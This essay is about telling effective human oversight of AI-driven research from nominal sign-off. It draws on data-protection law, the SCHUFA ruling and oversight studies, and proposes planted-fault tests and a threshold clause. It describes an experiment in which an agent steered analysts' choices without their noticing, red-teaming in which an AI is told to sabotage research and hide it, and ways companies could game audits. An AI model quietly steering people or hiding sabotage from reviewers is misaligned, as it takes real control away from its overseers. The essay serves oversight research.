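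Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* describes an experiment in which analysts made four decisions about method and then recommended whether to expand or end a policy. Each decision had two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Someone who automatically accepted the agent's option would therefore have made the same choice as the analysts in 86% of cases.

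Afterwards, the analysts accurately remembered most of their decisions, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Many might well have passed a comprehension audit, because they knew what they had done and could give good reasons for it.

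Since both options were defensible, following the agent wasn't a mistake, and some analysts may have been persuaded. The trial doesn't separate them from those who just went along. But if thousands of researchers use the same model, its preferences could lead them all to settle an open question the same way, even though each researcher could explain the choice.

An audit would still be worthwhile, because someone who understands a choice can reverse it when new evidence appears. But a company needs different evidence to find out who made the choice. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that scientists keep a short record of the choices AI shaped. Journals already ask whether researchers used AI, but not what it influenced, and Trattner points out that AI now helps decide what to study.

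The UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental science papers whose authors had used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network has developed an open protocol called TRACE for recording these decisions.

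In the filter experiment, a decision record could show that the agent proposed the question and the measure of success, and that the researcher accepted both without changes. An auditor could ask what alternatives the researcher had considered. Trattner wants researchers to keep the record during the work, which should make it more reliable than an explanation written afterwards. But if the researcher fills it in, it may be incomplete in the same way as the analysts' explanations, since people can leave out an influence they haven't noticed.

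Companies could avoid some of this by building the record from agents' logs, which show whether the agent or the researcher raised an option first. But the logs wouldn't show what the researcher was thinking. Someone who had privately compared both options and agreed with the agent would leave the same entry as someone who accepted its first suggestion without thinking.

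## Tests for a meaningful human contribution

Judges and regulators have often had to decide whether a person's approval of a computer's output was meaningful, without being able to see what the person was thinking. Most of their experience comes from decisions about individuals, such as whether to give someone a loan or a job.

### Token approval in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data protection authorities state in their guidance that a company cannot avoid the article just by having an employee sign every decision. If the employee routinely applies the computer's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities expect a reviewer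 to consider all the relevant data and to have the power and competence to change the decision.

A reviewer needs both the competence to recognize a wrong refusal and the authority to reverse it. A junior clerk may have only the competence, and a manager only the authority.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a less obvious case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU ruled that a score with such a "determining role" is itself the decision.

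The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could describe its score as mere preparation and escape Article 22. The applicant could then get no explanation from the agency, which officially decided nothing, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

An agent's written conclusion can play the same role as a credit score. In the filter experiment, the researcher formally decides whether to use the filter in the next large training run. But if researchers at that company follow such conclusions in almost all cases, the agent has in effect already decided. The rate of agreement is an imperfect test, because a bank whose staff carefully checked every low score and found it justified would also refuse almost all of those loans. The CJEU didn't have to distinguish careful checking from heavy reliance on the score,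 since the German court's question already assumed that the lender relied heavily on it.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025 as part of a package of reforms, but an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their position in October. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, so the reform was still a proposal.

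Under a similar test in the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This rule took full effect on February 5, 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify by regulation which arrangements count. For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much weaker standard. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A person who approved every decision unread would meet this standard but probably not the general one.

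The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the general rule, spent much of 2026 updating its guidance. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the new version as requiring a person with real authority who understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (automated decision-making) adds that a system that only applies a rule a person has already set isn't making a decision. Applied to research, this means a script that discards crashed runs is carrying out the researcher's decision if the researcher set that rule in advance.

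Many organisations still don't meet the standard. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement.

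American patent law deals with the different problem of whose idea an invention was. Only a human can be an inventor. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance under which a person who used AI had to contribute significantly to the conception of the invention to qualify as an inventor. Overseeing the AI or recognising the value of its output wasn't necessarily enough. The office replaced this guidance in November 2025. The new version treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the traditional standard of conception, under which the inventor must have formed in their mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

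### What carries over to a research team

Several of these ideas apply equally well to AI R&D. A signature is not evidence of involvement, a reviewer needs competence as well as authority, and the decisive step may come before the formal decision. Patent law also distinguishes between having a good idea and approving one.

Other parts don't apply well to AI research. Someone who is refused a loan knows about it and can complain, as the woman in the SCHUFA case did. Nobody outside an AI company is told when a researcher approves a flawed experiment, so the company or an auditor has to look for failures. Research decisions also vary much more than loan decisions. A bank employee could make a loan decision without a score, but the AI may be better at some research decisions than the person who approves them.

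The legal remedy would also be of little use. A person subject to a solely automated decision can usually demand that a human intervene. But if approval on a research team has become nominal, another approver's sign-off could be nominal too.

Patent law's focus on the original idea is too narrow for judging oversight, because a researcher can be excellent at finding flaws in an experiment that somebody else thought of. But having the original idea is still a contribution, and data protection law ignores it. A research team therefore needs separate tests for who originated the work and how well people controlled it.

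### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for control. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The overseer also needs self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An overseer who lacks any of these is ineffective, although Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

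On their account, people with the first three are morally responsible for the outcome. So a company that gives an approver half a minute per experiment can't fairly blame them for missing a flaw that takes an hour to find. Overseers seem to sense this. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash and less connected to it than people who had one. Asking approvers whether they feel they have a choice would be an easy first check, although people can feel in control when they aren't.

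Sterz and colleagues don't count engineering decisions as oversight, so their conditions leave out the person who thought of the experiment. Once that person's contribution is included, four tests seem suitable for AI R&D: origin of the idea, power to stop, understanding, and effect on results.

### Origin, power to stop and understanding

The origin test concerns who supplied the question, or the idea on which the result depends. Agents' logs contain some of the evidence, and companies can get more by asking researchers. Chan and colleagues propose a survey for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. Researchers would report whether AI generated the options they chose from, whether they adopted its recommendations without significant changes, and what oversight took place. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off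 form for training runs.

Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Researchers could also do so without realising it, like the analysts who repeated Claude's arguments as their own. A company could check what a researcher contributed by replacing their request with a generic one. Suppose a researcher asked an agent to test whether a new filter improves reasoning. The company gives another copy of the agent the same files and asks it only to improve the training data. If the copy proposes the filter experiment in most of 20 attempts, the researcher's question made little difference. If it never does, the researcher contributed something the agent would not have, though experts would still have to judge whether the idea was good.

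Credit for an idea should also end at some point. A person who chose a question in January did not choose the 400 follow-up questions that agents had pursued by June.

The second test is whether the person could have stopped the work. Permission lists, which record how much approval each action needs, are a good place to start, but Chan and colleagues note that a company may grant exceptions easily and that approval may be perfunctory. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that doesn't work. A company could find pseudo-options with a drill in which an approver refuses a request without warning and an auditor records whether the work stops, how long that takes and whether somebody overrules the refusal.

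People may also have the power to refuse but good reasons not to use it. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after overriding a system may let a doubtful output through because they can't explain their doubt. Asking for the same short explanation after an approval would remove that extra burden on overriding. An approver may have conflicting duties. The researcher in the filter experiment wants to deliver a better model and might get credit if the filter works, so a colleague with no stake in the result would be a better person to approve the conclusion.

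The most direct test of understanding is an oral examination without AI, such as a comprehension audit. Time records are weaker evidence, but they can show that someone had too little time to understand the work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers divide their day, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. Somebody who approved 60 changes in 30 minutes had an average of half a minute for each and can't have studied most of them. But the software would miss any thinking people do away from their screens.

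### Removing the approver

The last of the four, effect on results, needs a removal test. This test covers the remaining conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, because an approver who is too tired or unmotivated to check will have little effect on the results, however much power and knowledge they have.

Suppose AI submits 1,000 code changes, of which 50 are faulty. The table compares two approvers with an automatic yes, using invented numbers throughout.

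| | Automatic yes | First approver | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes rejected | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Faulty changes rejected | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Sound changes rejected | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Faulty changes approved | 50 | 30 | 49 |
| Share of faults caught | 0% | 40% | 2% |
| Approval rate | 100% | 97% | 99.8% |

The first approver misses 30 of 50 faults, but replacing them with automatic approval would let all 50 through. Replacing the second approver in the same way would let through only one more fault. By this measure, the second approver's team has de facto autonomy.

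Experts can measure the immediate difference between the first approver and an automatic yes by examining only the 30 changes the approver rejected, because both approve the other 970. They need to know how many faults are in those 970 only to calculate what share of all the faults the approver caught.

However, counting every fault equally can give the wrong answer. Suppose 49 of the faults would each take a day to repair, while the other would ruin a training run and waste 100 days. An automatic yes would then lose 149 days. The first approver would reduce that loss to 129 days if all 20 catches were one-day faults. The second would reduce it to 49 days if their only catch was the 100-day fault. The second approver, who looked like an automatic yes when faults were counted equally, would then have prevented five times as much damage as the first.

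Examining rejections also misses the later effects of the approver's decisions. An agent may write better changes after one is rejected, and a fault that is approved may distort the next ten experiments. A company could measure these effects by running several copies of a small project, some with the human approver and some with automatic approval, and comparing the final results. This would take much more computing power, since each copy has to run separately.

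Evidence from past defects is easier to gather. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-written code, experimental analyses and logs from training runs, and record what kind of review each received and which defects people found later. People tend to read the riskiest work most closely, so a fair comparison needs work of similar difficulty. Otherwise, closely read work could turn out no better than work people only glanced at, even if close reading helped. People may also disagree about what counts as a defect in an experiment, and some defects take years to appear.

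### Why the approval rate misleads

The two approval rates, 97% and 99.8%, look similar even though the first approver caught 20 times as many faults. A perfect reviewer would have approved 95%. If the AI then improved until only one change in 1,000 was faulty, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%, which is more than the nearly useless second approver did. A company therefore can't set a maximum approval rate without knowing what share of changes are faulty.

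Randomly sending some changes to the approver and others to automatic approval would avoid this problem, but it takes a lot of data. The first approver reduces the share of submitted changes that are both faulty and approved from 5% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 1,500 changes in each group. For the second approver, who reduces the share from 5% to 4.9%, it would need about 740,000 in each group.

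### Planting faults

A company can learn more from far fewer changes by adding faults on purpose and counting how many the approver catches. Suppose it puts 20 known faults into the first approver's normal queue over three months, and the approver catches eight. The estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of catching eight or more if the true rate were 19%, and the same chance of catching eight or fewer if it were 64%.

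That range is too wide to rank careful approvers, but it easily separates them from nominal ones. An approver who catches 2% of faults has about a 67% chance of catching none of the 20, while for one who catches 40% the chance is less than one in 20,000. With 200 planted faults and 80 catches, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

The method works even if the AI almost never makes mistakes, because the company adds mistakes deliberately. It may also help people stay alert. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad happens when they don't. They also cite evidence that training with system errors makes people better at spotting errors later.

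How informative the catch rate is depends on which faults are planted. If most of them are misspelled variable names, a high catch rate is little evidence that the approver would notice that two models had trained for different lengths of time. Past faults that were found only after review are a better source, because they are realistic and a reviewer has already missed them. The set should include flawed designs and unsupported conclusions as well as bugs. The company also has to remove any planted fault the approver misses before anyone uses the change.

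When an AI reviewer also checks the work, the number of faults the approver catches can overstate what the approver adds. Suppose the AI flags 12 of the 20 faults, including seven of the eight that the approver catches. Without the approver, the company would miss only one more fault. To measure the approver's contribution, the company should use faults that its automated checks have already missed.

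Unlike planted faults, the red-teaming that Chan and colleagues propose involves instructing an AI to sabotage research in a controlled environment and measuring how often a company's oversight systems detect it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated systems, not the understanding of the people in charge. A company could test people the same way by giving the sabotaged work to its usual approvers. It should report these results separately from those for planted faults, since somebody who finds ordinary mistakes may still miss one that an AI has tried to hide.

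### When a good approver is not enough

An approver can pass every test and still let too many faults through. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation can narrow this gap, for example by giving researchers more time to check results or by making fewer errors than people. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to check, raising the stakes of each decision or leaving fewer people who know the systems well.

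The gap can grow even while the AI improves. Suppose the first approver's AI improves and only 2% of its changes are faulty instead of 5%, but it submits 5,000 changes instead of 1,000. It then submits 100 faulty changes. If the approver still catches 40% of them, 60 get through, twice as many as before. If the approver has the same hours for five times the work and their catch rate falls to 8%, 92 get through.

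*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions from Sterz and colleagues to the design of oversight jobs and stresses stimulating tasks, autonomy and a sense that the work matters. A job with these qualities may keep an approver attentive for longer, but it won't give them time to read 5,000 changes.

### A clause for nominal approval

Bodkin and colleagues criticise the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose because none has a value at which a company must act. The existing thresholds have such values but don't cover nominal approval. A clause combining the metrics with the thresholds might read as follows.

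1. A contribution to a new model counts as autonomous if AI did most of the work and no person effectively approved it before the company relied on it.
2. Approval is effective only if:
   - the work waited for the approver's decision, and the approver could refuse without anyone else's permission;
   - the approver, or another person responsible for the work, can explain it to an independent examiner without AI; and
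   - in the previous three months, the approver caught at least six of 20 planted faults that automated checks had missed, and rejected no more than 5% of sound work.
3. A person who chose the question, or supplied an idea on which the result depends, has contributed that part. The parts that AI did still need effective approval.
4. Approval that the company has not tested counts as ineffective.
5. If more than 10% of the contributions to a new model are autonomous, the company must treat its threshold for automated AI R&D as crossed.

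Catching six of 20 faults is a low standard because the clause is meant to identify nominal approval, not to certify good oversight. An approver who catches 40% of faults would pass about 87% of the time, and one who catches 10% would pass about 1% of the time. The first approver would fail about one test in eight through bad luck, so the clause should allow a second test with new faults. The 10% limit in the previous paragraph is a guess. A regulator could adjust such figures as AI changes, much as British ministers can specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

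Under the clause, an agent can work alone for a long time without its work counting as autonomous. After Gemini 4 Argon's 11-hour run at Google, for example, people rejected four of its six optimisations, so they had the power to refuse. If they could also explain the two they accepted and passed the test with planted faults, the run would not count as autonomous. The filter experiment probably would, because the researcher could refuse each of the four requests but may not be able to explain what they approved.

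The fourth paragraph matters most for a company that has never tested whether its approvers make a difference, because that company would face the same consequence as one that failed the test.

### Gaming the clause

Rejecting changes at random wouldn't help an approver pass without reading them. To catch six of 20 faults on average, they would have to reject 30% of all changes, including 30% of the sound ones, which is far above the 5% limit. Adding trivial corrections wouldn't help either, because fixing a comment doesn't catch a fault.

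An approver could cheat more effectively by asking another AI to find the faults and passing on its answers. They might then catch 15 of 20, but a script could do the same. If an approver uses an AI reviewer, the company should run that reviewer alone on the same changes and credit the approver only with what it missed. This comparison would still credit approvers who use AI well, for example by recognising which of 40 warnings are serious.

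The company has more opportunities to cheat than the approver. It could plant easy faults, warn people when a test was coming, or assign its best reviewers to the teams being tested. It could also claim that people did most of the work that AI did, just as employers described their recruitment tools as mere support. Chan and colleagues expect that some companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent third parties corroborate their figures. An outside group could choose the faults and the test dates, and compare the company's account of who did the work with the agents' logs.

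It would be harder to prevent companies from dividing the work differently. A company could split one large AI-written change into 50 small ones that look harmless separately, or hide ten autonomous experiments in a single project that a person directed. Defining a contribution by its purpose, as Bodkin and colleagues do for their audits, reduces this problem, but auditors must still judge what belongs together.

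### The cost

Testing an approver takes little time compared with the reviewing itself. At 20 minutes per change, a person needs 333 hours to review 1,000 changes, or about two months of full-time work. Adding twenty changes with planted faults increases the review time by less than seven hours. If an expert needs two hours to prepare each fault, all twenty take 40 hours, but the company can use the same set to test several approvers as long as they don't discuss it.

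Reviewing is the main burden, and it grows with AI output. A company could limit it by having people review only the cases that need them. Sterz and colleagues describe a method for classification tasks in which a system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, this is more accurate than letting people choose freely. Research conclusions rarely come with a comparable guarantee, so a company would have to decide by other means which ones to leave unread, and the clause would count those as autonomous.

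### Whether it matters who contributed

One objection is that automated research is dangerous because it is fast. The clause would not cover a company that doubled its pace of progress while its researchers still checked everything, but it would cover a slow team with nominal approval. This is a good reason to keep the acceleration multipliers alongside the clause. But speed is a late sign of lost oversight. Chan and colleagues point out that progress can stay slow while a single task still depends on people, and that automating that task could then speed progress up dramatically while barely changing the measures of automation. If the last human task is an approval that nobody takes seriously, a company can remove it quickly, and the clause would apply before it did.

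Another objection is that the danger depends on what the AI does, so an approver's score at catching faults doesn't indicate how dangerous the AI is. If an AI works honestly and makes fewer mistakes than people, nominal approval does little harm. *Don't blame me* supports part of this. It suggests that an overseer's limited knowledge and influence may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance rather than prevent ethical harm. But if an AI is trying to sabotage research, an approver who catches 40% of ordinary faults may catch none of its sabotage.

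This objection is right about what the tests measure, but a company usually learns whether its AI is honest and reliable by having somebody check its work. A company whose approvers don't check has less evidence about the AI's conduct, just when it relies on that conduct the most. It might replace that evidence with automated monitoring, red-teaming or proofs that a computer can verify. If those are strong enough, the company should be able to continue without human approval, so an automatic halt is too blunt a response to crossing the threshold. It would be better to require the company to show an outside party why the work is safe when no person is effectively checking it.
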